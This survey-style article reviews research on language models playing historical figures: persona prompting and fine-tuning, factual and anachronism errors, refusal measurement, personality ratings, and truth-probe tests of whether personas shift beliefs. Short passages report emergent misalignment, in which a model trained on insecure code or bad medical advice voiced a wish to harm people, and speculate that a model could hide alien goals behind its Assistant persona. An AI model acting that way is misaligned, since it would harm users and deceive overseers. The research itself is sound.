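# How language models play historical figures: accuracy, stereotypes, and refusals for controversial and admired people

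## What does it mean for a language model to play a historical figure?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write in the voice of a real person from the past or make choices on that person's behalf. A pupil can put questions to a simulated Marie Curie, and a researcher can ask a simulated Stalin to pick between two job applicants. The character the model takes on is its persona, and the text that assigns the character ("Imagine you are Isaac Newton") is the persona prompt. Researchers want to know how closely such portrayals match the historical person, and whether simulated people rely on stereotypes when judging others or are themselves portrayed as stereotypes. They also want to know why a model may refuse to play some figures but not others.

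### How a model comes to imitate someone

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of books, articles, code and web pages.

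A language model can correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned the procedure for long multiplication, an example given in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Similarly, continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. For Newton or Gandhi, the training text includes surviving letters and speeches, along with biographies, school essays, novels and forum arguments. There is probably far more text about most famous people than by them, so an imitation draws on their reputation as well as their words.

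After pre-training, a language model only continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on conversations, rewarding replies that follow the user's instructions helpfully and accurately. Part of this process, called safety training, teaches the model to decline or soften harmful answers, often through reinforcement learning with ratings from people or another model as the reward. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, noted that such guardrails reduce harm but can also make a model less creative. When a user asks a model to play Hitler, its training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training, which favours caution.

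### Ways to assign a persona

The simplest way to have a model play a character is to give it a one-line instruction. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), gives the example "You are now a British nobleman; please answer the following questions elegantly." The model fills in everything else from its training. Wang and colleagues warn that a model prompted this way tends to slip out of character over a long conversation, or when the scene changes or the character has to make a decision.

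A detailed system prompt gives more control over the portrayal. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, placed before the conversation, that users normally do not see.) Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, wrote one for Charles Darwin. It places him in Victorian England around 1882, specifies modest, evidence-driven prose, and lists natural selection and geology among the things he knows. It rules out genes, DNA and all later science, and forbids any mention of being an AI. When a user asks who he is, the model introduces itself as Darwin, formerly of Down House in Kent, and goes on to discuss barnacles and earthworms. Some profiles are more detailed, such as the one in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), which also covers clothing, catchphrases,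 class position and the turning points of a life.

Example answers can get a model to play a historical figure without any instruction. Sturgeon and colleagues put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the context, the text the model reads before it replies. The answers are in the first person and never name the figure. For Darwin, a question might be about his boyhood hobby, with beetle collecting as the answer. The model continues in the same way, and it takes on the character more fully as the number of examples grows.

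Retrieved documents give the model facts during the conversation. The system stores passages about the character, searches them for ones relevant to the latest question, and adds those to the prompt. If a user asks Darwin about the Galápagos, the system would retrieve the matching pages of his journal. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, CHARMAP, which made a model's choices on behalf of characters in novels more consistent.

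The most laborious method is further training, or fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. In *Character-LLM*, an early example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Newton, Socrates and the fictional Lord Voldemort. They started from a profile, usually the person's Wikipedia page, and had a language model list scenes that had probably occurred in the character's life. The same model then expanded each scene into a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. For each character, they trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, on 1,400 to 2,200 scenes. A few "protective" scenes trained the model to show ignorance of things outside the character's time. In these, somebody presses the character about a subject such as computer programming, and the character is baffled. The method's weak point is that a model invented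 the details of the scenes, so the Beethoven model was trained on conversations that never took place.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, using ten historical figures and five generic characters from past periods. With the detailed system prompt alone, the model answered every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character. Its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, averaged 59 out of 100 when a second model rated how in-character they were. Fine-tuning on 300 sample answers, with the system prompt still in place, raised that average to about 87, but a high rating does not mean an answer is historically accurate. Neither method much changed what the model internally represents as true.

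### Speaking, deciding and describing

A language model can speak as a historical figure, predict what the figure would decide, or describe the figure, and people often treat these tasks as one. When the model speaks as the figure, it produces words the person might have said, and a reader can compare them with the person's known style, opinions and knowledge.

When a model predicts a person's decision, its output is a choice, and sometimes there is a right answer to check it against. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) mentions models of individual Supreme Court justices that forecast their rulings. Often there is no such answer. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read job advertisements from an Indian government portal and choose between two equally qualified applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X. They repeated the exercise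 from the perspective of 99 historical figures, including Newton. Nobody knows whom Newton would have interviewed for a job in India in 2021, so the choices tell us very little about him, though they are evidence about what the model associates with his name.

A language model stays in its ordinary role when it describes a historical figure rather than playing one. A user who writes "Tell me about Edward Snowden" is asking for an account of the man who leaked American surveillance secrets. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) makes a similar distinction between playing a character and talking about one.

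Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A model may describe Stalin at length but refuse to play him. It may also imitate a character's voice but make decisions the character would not make. Wang and colleagues report that models made highly inconsistent decisions for characters in novels when the prompt did not spell out the personality. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish the form of a simulation (appearance and style) from its content (what the person might say or do). They treat fidelity, or how faithfully the simulation should capture the person, as a separate choice for the designer.

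Which of these tasks a model needs to do depends on how it is used. Khan Academy's teaching assistant, Khanmigo, lets pupils talk with historical figures, as do various commercial chat apps. In 2023, the Musée d'Orsay in Paris let visitors talk with a simulated Vincent van Gogh. Game studios can use role-playing models for characters that no human player controls. Social scientists use models in place of survey respondents or experimental subjects, and one project simulated the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real individuals. In a bias audit, such as the hiring study, researchers keep the task the same, change the persona and check whether the model treats people differently.

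### The chatbot as a character

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model is playing a role even when no one has asked it to adopt a persona. In the set-up they described, every conversation begins with a hidden text that introduces a dialogue and briefly describes a helpful assistant. The model plays that part because the most probable continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. They were writing mainly about models before safety training, and they offered role-play as a way to talk about a model's beliefs and intentions without claiming that it has either.

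They also thought a language model was more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, giving answers that merely fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A persona prompt probably works in much the same way. "You are Isaac Newton" leaves room for the alchemist, the official who ran the Royal Mint and the genius under the apple tree, and each exchange narrows the range.

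Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into the persona selection model, in which pre-training gives a model a large repertoire of characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On the persona account, the training made a malicious character more probable, so the malice also appeared in other conversations. A study of the model's internal activity fits this explanation. One pattern of activity strongly controlled the bad behaviour, and the same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

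Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they consider a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model may be a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it plays. At the other, it may have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. Between these, training may add a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

This uncertainty matters for historical figures because it leaves open who is answering when a chatbot plays Stalin. If the Assistant is playing him, a refusal is the Assistant declining the role, and its scruples should carry over into the performance. If the persona prompt replaces the Assistant, those scruples might not carry over.

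### Refusals and stereotypes

A refusal is a reply in which the model does not do what the user asked, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that get such a reply. The rate depends on what researchers count as a refusal. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi searched each reply for "Mr." and "Ms." and counted it as a refusal if it contained both or neither. That rule counts principled objections to choosing by gender along with replies that drift off topic. Both kinds appeared when they gave the model personalities instead of historical names. With a disagreeable persona, the model refused on ethical grounds and cited discrimination, while with personas low in conscientiousness or emotional stability, it sounded disengaged or anxious.

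Researchers call a refusal false when the request was harmless. It is debatable whether any refusal in the hiring task is false, because the applicants differ only in gender and declining to choose may be the best answer.

A stereotype is a common belief about a group, for instance that women are caring and men assertive. A stereotyped decision follows the belief and ignores the individual case. A simulated Gandhi would be making stereotyped decisions if he recommended women only for nursing jobs. A simulation flattens the person it portrays when it reduces them to one trait of their group or reputation, for example if the simulated Gandhi could talk about nothing except non-violence.

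### Who counts as controversial or admired?

Any claim that models refuse controversial figures more often than admired ones needs a way to tell the two apart. The 99 figures in the hiring study come from *Biography of the Millennium*, a 1999 list of influential people from the American television network A&E, which includes Hitler and Stalin as well as Shakespeare and Elvis Presley. "Controversial" and "broadly admired" are Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's own descriptions, and they are hard to apply consistently. For example, the study counts Margaret Sanger, the American birth-control campaigner, as both a controversial figure and a prominent advocate of women's rights. Her support for eugenics has damaged her reputation since her lifetime, so the label depends on the period as well as on who applies it.

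A figure's portrayal also depends on the model. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages each model supported. They first asked for a plain description of the person. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model that description and asked it to rate the writer's likely opinion of the person on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

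Models from American companies, answering in English, were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The models date from 2024, so the rankings may have changed, and the study did not try to establish what caused the differences. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

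Fame is easier to measure, but it is no substitute. Buyl and colleagues chose most of their figures with a popularity score:

score = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

Here L is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how unevenly those views are spread over time. The score does not measure whether people admire or condemn the person.

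A better measure might be an opinion poll from a stated country and year, or the two-step rating, run on the same model whose refusals are being studied. The rating seems more useful for explaining refusals, because a model can respond only to the reputation it has learned, which may differ from public opinion. Its drawback is that the same model writes the description and grades it. With either measure, researchers need to keep refusals out of the rating. Otherwise a figure may be labeled "controversial" partly because the model refused to play them.

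## How accurate are the portrayals?

It helps to judge four kinds of accuracy separately: biographical fact, the limits of what the person could have known, values and judgement, and manner of speech. A simulated Marie Curie, for example, might give the correct years for her two Nobel Prizes but then discuss the Second World War, which began five years after she died. She could also get every fact right and still sound nothing like the real Curie.

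Researchers can check biographical facts against records. They can also partly check whether the model stays within what the historical figure could have known, since nobody knows about events after their own death. For manner of speech, they can compare the model's sentences with letters and books from the time, though a person or a program still has to decide how close the match is. Values are the hardest to test. Researchers can compare the model's answer with any opinion the figure wrote down, but if the question never came up, they can only ask judges what seems plausible.

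Early tests relied entirely on judges. For Character-LLM, Shao and colleagues prepared 1,307 interview questions for their nine characters and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers from 1 to 7 on values, personality, memory of the character's life, avoidance of knowledge the character should lack, and stability over a long conversation. The trained characters beat two other models of the same size on everything except values, and did about as well as the much larger ChatGPT. Shao and colleagues suspected that their models lost points on values because they gave shorter answers, which would mean the scores partly reflected length.

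A judge like this can also miss invented details. When an interviewer asked about Beethoven's parents, the model trained to play him described a harsh father, as is well documented, and a mother who supported him during his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues presented the answer as a success because it sounded more like a person remembering his childhood than ChatGPT's Wikipedia-like reply did.

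### Biographical and historical facts

In *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay*, Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter (2026) checked facts by hand. They built a text game that ran for three months in 2025 at a public exhibition in Vienna. The player is a time traveller sent back to 1936, shortly before a former student murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick, a founder of the Vienna Circle. A language model narrates the story and offers four possible actions at each turn. Its instructions were to stick to historical facts and end the game after ten turns. Visitors could choose between Mistral, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3.1.

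The exhibition produced 206 game logs, of which 79 had at least five moves by the player. Glasauer and colleagues used another model to extract the names of people from these 79, then cleaned up the list and checked the remaining 37 names themselves. They found no historical record of six of them, and another seven people never appeared in person. That left 24 real people whom the traveller met, and only eight of them could have been in Vienna in July 1936. Two of the eight were Schlick and his murderer. Without those two, whom the plot requires, the figure is six out of 22. (The study dates the murder to July. It took place on 22 June, but this hardly affects who could have been in the city.)

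For more data, a second copy of each model played the visitor. Seven models produced 70 full games with 89 names, and the results were similar.

These numbers may make a typical game look worse than it was, because each person counts once, however many games they appeared in, and the murderer alone came up in 32 of the 79 logs. Llama 3.1 named an average of 4.2 people per game and GPT-4o only 1.9, so GPT-4o had fewer chances to make a mistake. Still, the instruction to stick to historical facts clearly did not work very well.

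Newer models answer direct factual questions well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers drawn from 187 texts of the time. Several recent models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, scored above 90% on the questions about knowledge and inference. These questions cover the period in general, and many come from reference books and textbooks, so the scores do not show that the same models would get a particular person's life right. They also do not show whether a newer game master would still place people in Vienna who were elsewhere.

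### What the person could not have known

Shao and colleagues tested whether a simulated Beethoven would show knowledge the composer could not have had by asking him to write a sorting program in Python. Their trained Beethoven answered the question at first. After they added fewer than 100 "protective" training scenes, in which the character is baffled by modern things, he said he did not understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT's Beethoven, created with only a prompt, said he had never heard of Python but went on to compare sorting algorithms with arranging notes in a composition.

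*TimeChara* (2024) defines more precisely what a character should know at a given time. It places characters from novels at 219 different points in their stories and asks about later events, earlier events the character witnessed, and earlier events the character missed. The full set has about 11,000 questions, but the main experiments used 600 because judging all of them with GPT-4 was expensive. The questions about missed events also matter for historical figures, who didn't know everything that happened in their lifetimes. During the Battle of Waterloo, for example, Napoleon could not have known what Wellington was telling his officers.

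*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how models playing historical figures answer questions about the years before and after the figure's death. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, using a short prompt that assigned the role and asked for only the answer. They then asked who the nth US president was, or who was president in a given year, covering the period from 30 years before the person's death to 30 years after it. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time.

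The evaluation used three metrics. The abstention rate is the share of replies in which the model declines to answer or says that the character would not know. The answer rate is the share of replies that contain an explicit answer. Conditional accuracy is the share of non-abstaining replies that are correct. Ideally, the model would always answer questions about the years before the character's death and always abstain on questions about the years after it.

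None of the models came close to consistently abstaining from questions about events after the person's death. Llama abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 9.6%. Llama still answered 93.8% of these questions. Abstention and answer rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline and answer in the same reply, as Llama did in about 60% of its abstentions. When asked about the 46th president, a simulated Marie Curie first said she did not know, then cited her husband, who died in 1906: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

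Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano abstained less than 3% of the time. Bai and colleagues accept that answering could be reasonable, since some users may want a Marilyn Monroe who can talk about current politics. But role-play also introduced errors. All four models answered every question correctly without a persona, but with one, accuracy fell to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, and barely changed for Claude. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living people, so the characters being dead does not fully explain the drop.

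One cause that Bai and colleagues propose is that a model in role does not reliably track whether its character is dead. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to tell dead people from living ones. On Llama, the probes were almost 100% accurate with prompts for information about the person, but only about 85% with prompts to play the person. They were also less accurate for years close to the death, with or without role-play. This fits the behaviour of Llama and Claude, which abstained gradually more often in the years after the death, with no sharp change at the date itself.

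The second proposed cause is that role-play distorts how the model represents time. A probe that estimated the year of a presidential term from Llama's internal activity had a typical error of 2.6 years without a persona and 10.8 years with one. For Gemma, the error rose from 2.2 to 5.4 years. The probe still put the terms in nearly the right order, so the persona seems to have shifted the timeline more than it scrambled it.

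This second explanation is less convincing for another test in the same study, which asked whether an artwork came out in a particular year. Llama's accuracy fell from 85% to 38.6% in role, but its probe error for artworks rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, which can hardly explain the drop. The questions were yes/no, so the persona may instead have changed how readily the model answered yes.

A stricter prompt gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event before answering. Llama's abstention rate for events after the character's death rose by 75.5 points, to about 94%, and Gemma's rose by 66.1 points. But accuracy dropped by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma. Bai and colleagues think the stricter instructions immersed the model more deeply in the character, which made its timeline even less accurate.

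These were mostly small models, and newer ones seem much better at recognising what people of a given date could not have known. Chronologic has 234 questions in its knowledge and inference group, and 62 of them ask for information not available at the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the group. Even if all its errors were on those 62 questions, it would have got about 85% of them right. However, the questions state the date and ask for an answer that fits the knowledge of the time, so they are closer to the stricter prompt than to a bare "You are Marie Curie".

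A model can also avoid mentioning later events more easily than it can reason without knowledge of them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. For example, someone might ask a simulated banker in the summer of 1929 whether shares are a safe investment. The model could avoid mentioning that October's crash and still give unusually cautious advice because its training data includes the crash.

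Training a model only on old text avoids most of this problem. The largest such models include Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Later material can still get into an old collection, so these models need checking. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) includes a test for knowledge of events after the model's cutoff. The bigger drawback is that these models are much less capable. On Chronologic, the conversational version of Talkie scored only 22.6% on knowledge and inference.

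### Manner of speech

Prompting alone was not enough to make GPT-4o write like someone from the early twentieth century. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave the model passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date texts mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century, and giving the model 20 examples instead of one did not help. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages was enough to fool the program.

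Human readers were harder to fool, but they also found the task difficult. Underwood and colleagues picked topics that people understood differently in 1914, such as beriberi, which many writers then blamed on a fungus instead of a vitamin deficiency. Three experts read the models' answers and judged whether someone could plausibly have written them that year. The experts agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914 and had no clear rule for deciding how prejudiced a writer of the time ought to sound.

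Asking other experts to compare answers worked better. They saw four answers to the same question and had to find the one from a real book. They chose correctly 56% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, much more often than GPT-4o's (10%) or GPT-4o-mini's (4%).

Chronologic built on this method. For its harder writing questions, a judge model compares each answer one-on-one with real passages and with decoys, and the results are converted into a score, much like a chess rating. Real period passages average 90 on this scale. On the writing tasks, GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Six human readers also compared pairs of answers, and their choices suggest that each 10-point gap adds about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, a reader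 would choose GPT-5.6 over GPT-4o about 73% of the time.

The best models can now write period prose that a dating program places close to the intended year. GPT-6 Astra was off by about four years on average, but it scored only 23.7 out of 100 on a separate test of whether its text could pass for human writing of the period. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate whatever makes old prose different from modern prose. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" when they should not, and women are too pious. When reasoning models were shown one of their own poor answers next to a real passage, they picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time.

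Chronologic mostly tests the voices of types of people, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and avoids well-known authors. A model might find a famous voice like Lincoln's easier to imitate, because there is more of his writing to learn from. But readers might also notice mistakes more easily, because they know what Lincoln sounds like.

### Values and judgement

Some of Chronologic's questions test whether a model can match an opinion that a real person wrote down. One is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum on education. One of the wrong answers, that Macaulay's support was decisive, comes from a British colonial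 commission of 1882. A model that knows the history but cannot take Basu's side could easily choose the wrong answer.

To test whether models use this kind of background, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer and publication. Its score on the writing tasks fell from 68 to 54.3, which shows that the model used the descriptions. But it kept most of its score even with the wrong ones, so a good result on these tasks partly reflects general writing ability and is only limited evidence that the model has captured a particular person's outlook.

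This approach works only for opinions that survive in writing. When a pupil asks a model playing Gandhi about social media, the answer can't be compared with Gandhi's own view because he never wrote about it. A judge can say whether the answer is consistent with what Gandhi wrote about other things, but two well-informed judges could reasonably disagree.

### Judgements of personality

Researchers have also tested how accurately models judge famous people's personalities, usually on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures on a ten-item questionnaire with the average ratings of 600 people. The correlations ranged from 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness, where 1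 would be perfect agreement. Individual human raters matched the average less well, at 0.56 to 0.66.

The prompt asked how far "most people" would agree with each description, so the study measured reputation and cannot show whether that reputation is fair. Part of the agreement also reflects how popular each person is. An earlier paper, *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), predicted people's ratings from GPT-3's internal representation of each name. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.88, but they fell to 0.53 to 0.70 after controlling for likability and demographics, so the representations still contain a good deal of information about specific traits.

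Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used almost the same prompt to have Llama 3.1 8B rate the 99 figures in their hiring study, and some of the results are strange. Princess Diana scores the same as Stalin on agreeableness and only slightly higher than Hitler. Bill Gates scores well above all three.

The scoring method helps to explain what these numbers mean. For each trait, the model rates two opposite descriptions from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). For agreeableness, these are "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome". The second rating is reversed, so that 1 becomes 7, and the two are averaged:

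score = (warm + (8 − quarrelsome)) / 2

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi repeated this ten times and took the mean. Working backwards from a score gives the average gap between the two ratings:

| Figure | Agreeableness | "Warm" rating minus "quarrelsome" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson Mandela | 5.90 | +3.8 |
| Mahatma Gandhi | 5.40 | +2.8 |
| Bill Gates | 4.95 | +1.9 |
| Princess Diana | 3.65 | −0.7 |
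| Joseph Stalin | 3.65 | −0.7 |
| Adolf Hitler | 3.30 | −1.4 |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | 2.85 | −2.3 |

Beethoven has the lowest score and Mandela the highest, and about four in five figures are within one point of the midpoint, 4. One possible reason is that the model tends to agree with any description it is given. If it gives Hitler a 6 for "warm" and a 6 for "quarrelsome", his score is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. Two 2s would also give him a 4. If Hitler scored 1.5 in runs where the ratings reflected the descriptions, but the model gave both descriptions the same rating in 70% of runs, his average would be 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.25, close to the reported 3.3. A weaker tendency to agree that added one point to both ratings would not change the score, unless one of them was already at the top of the scale.

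There is good evidence that models have such habits when they describe themselves. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared agreement with opposite statements on a five-point scale and found a bias towards agreeing of 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the average for people was close to zero. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models, five of which answered every item with the same number. Habits of this kind, in either direction, accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Larger and more capable models were less affected, but the habits were still present.

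Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the hiring study, may lean the other way, toward answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked it and four other models questions about legal texts in several wordings. When he turned two-option questions in English into yes/no questions, Llama chose the second option, now "no", 1,391 times out of 3,394, up from 479. When he asked whether it disagreed, it said "no" 1,390 times, even though "no" now meant the opposite. The direction makes no difference to the personality scores, since two low ratings also average out to 4.

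None of these studies tested how models rate other people, so this remains a guess about the 99 figures. It also doesn't explain Diana's score of 3.65, because giving both descriptions the same rating can pull a warm person's score down only to 4. Nor does it explain some extreme scores the model gave for other traits, such as 2.15 for Stalin's openness and 6.4 for Florence Nightingale's conscientiousness. The simplest explanation may be that a small model is bad at this task. Even ChatGPT-3.5's ratings had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.77 with human ratings, depending on the trait, so ChatGPT-4's good results are weak evidence of how well Llama 3.1 8B performs.

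The separate ratings for the two descriptions would help settle this, because a habit of agreeing would produce high numbers on both. Knowing the exact wording the model read would also help, since the hiring study lists the positive description as "sympathetic, warm" in one place and "agreeable, kind" in another. Until then, the scores are best treated as a rough record of what this model associates with each name, and small differences between figures probably mean very little.

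### Fame and thin records

Cao and Kosinski found that ChatGPT-4's personality ratings of public figures were slightly closer to people's ratings when the figures' Wikipedia pages had more views. This might be expected, because training data probably contains more text about famous people. The correlation was only 0.15, so page views accounted for about 2% of the variation in how closely the ratings matched. All 226 figures were well known, and the effect could be larger in a study that included obscure ones.

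There is less direct evidence about people who left few records. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations and found that giving them an expert role worked better than having them look up documents, which usually helps with factual questions. The available collections had little good material on ancient history, and the retrieved passages were often noisy or not relevant enough to help. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) predicts that simulations will be less reliable for earlier periods, non-Western traditions and minority languages, but its experiments covered only contemporary fiction in English.

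Records can also be plentiful but one-sided. Underwood and colleagues point out that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, so even a perfect score on their benchmark would not mean a model could represent an ordinary person from 1850. The same problem affects some famous individuals. Among the characters that Shao and colleagues trained models to play, Socrates and Spartacus left no writings, and much of what survives about Cleopatra comes from Roman authors who sided with her enemies. A model that plays Socrates well matches the accounts of Plato and a few other writers, and nobody can check how close those accounts are to the man himself.

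## Does a model in role take on the figure's beliefs?

A simulated Charles Darwin may tell a user that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space. The model playing him was trained on plenty of text explaining that the aether does not exist. The user cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model is producing a line that suits the character or the persona has changed what the model treats as true.

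To tell these possibilities apart, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to read from the model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, and checked whether the model would stand by its claims. They use "belief" as shorthand for the results of these tests and do not claim that a language model literally believes anything.

### The aether and the orbiting Sun

Sturgeon and colleagues sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the figure would have accepted them. Their examples for Darwin are:

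| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between falsehoods accepted in the figure's time, such as the aether, and falsehoods already rejected by then, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. A model that tracks only present-day truth should treat the two alike, but one that takes on Darwin's beliefs when playing him should treat the aether as closer to true. Historical figures suit this test because their mistakes are on record, whereas the beliefs of a fictional character such as Lord Voldemort are largely unknown.

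The 15 core personas were ten real people, including Herodotus, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. Each had 120 statements of each kind, half about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements, so the beliefs attributed to Darwin, for example, partly reflect another language model's account of what a Victorian naturalist believed.

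### How a truth probe works

The method comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which found that large models represent true and false statements differently enough for a simple linear rule to separate them. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the Darwin study, the list has 8,192 numbers. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded these numbers for 800 true and 800 false statements, with no persona in place, and fitted a weight to each position in the list:

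score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂h₈₁₉₂ + b

Here the h values are the model's internal numbers, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. The weights are fitted to give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. To test a persona, the researchers gave the model the persona and then a statement such as the one about the aether, and calculated the score at the last token.

Raw scores shift with the format of the conversation, so they also used a calibrated scale:

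calibrated score = (score − F) / (T − F)

F and T are the average scores of the false and true statements, so a statement at 0 scores like a typical false statement and one at 1 like a typical true statement. Because fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

### Speaking like Darwin without defending him

With the detailed system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the figure. Persona fine-tuning raised its in-character rating from 59 to 86.8 out of 100, but that rating can rise without any change in the model's beliefs.

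Giving the model only examples was less reliable. With 32 questions and answers about the person's life, it adopted the identity about half the time. The rate was 80% to 100% for the more famous figures and zero for some obscure ones.

Persona fine-tuning moved the period falsehoods only 0.05 towards "true" on the calibrated scale. The model also gave them up readily when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a period falsehood into the conversation as if the model had just said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended the claim 14.2% of the time. When challenged about the aether, their simulated Darwin apologised that he was "no physicist" and said the question was beyond him.

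That answer is in character, since the model was prompted to play Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because when a claim was true by today's knowledge and the figure would also have accepted it, the fine-tuned models defended it 64.9% of the time.

Another test used a question whose answer depended on the false claim. For the aether, the question might be whether light could cross completely empty space. The fine-tuned model based its answer on the claim 34.5% of the time.

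Two other kinds of training had larger effects. In character training, the researchers wrote a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also trained models to show emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour seen in the model trained on insecure code. They trained the Llama version on bad medical advice, without a historical persona.

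| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

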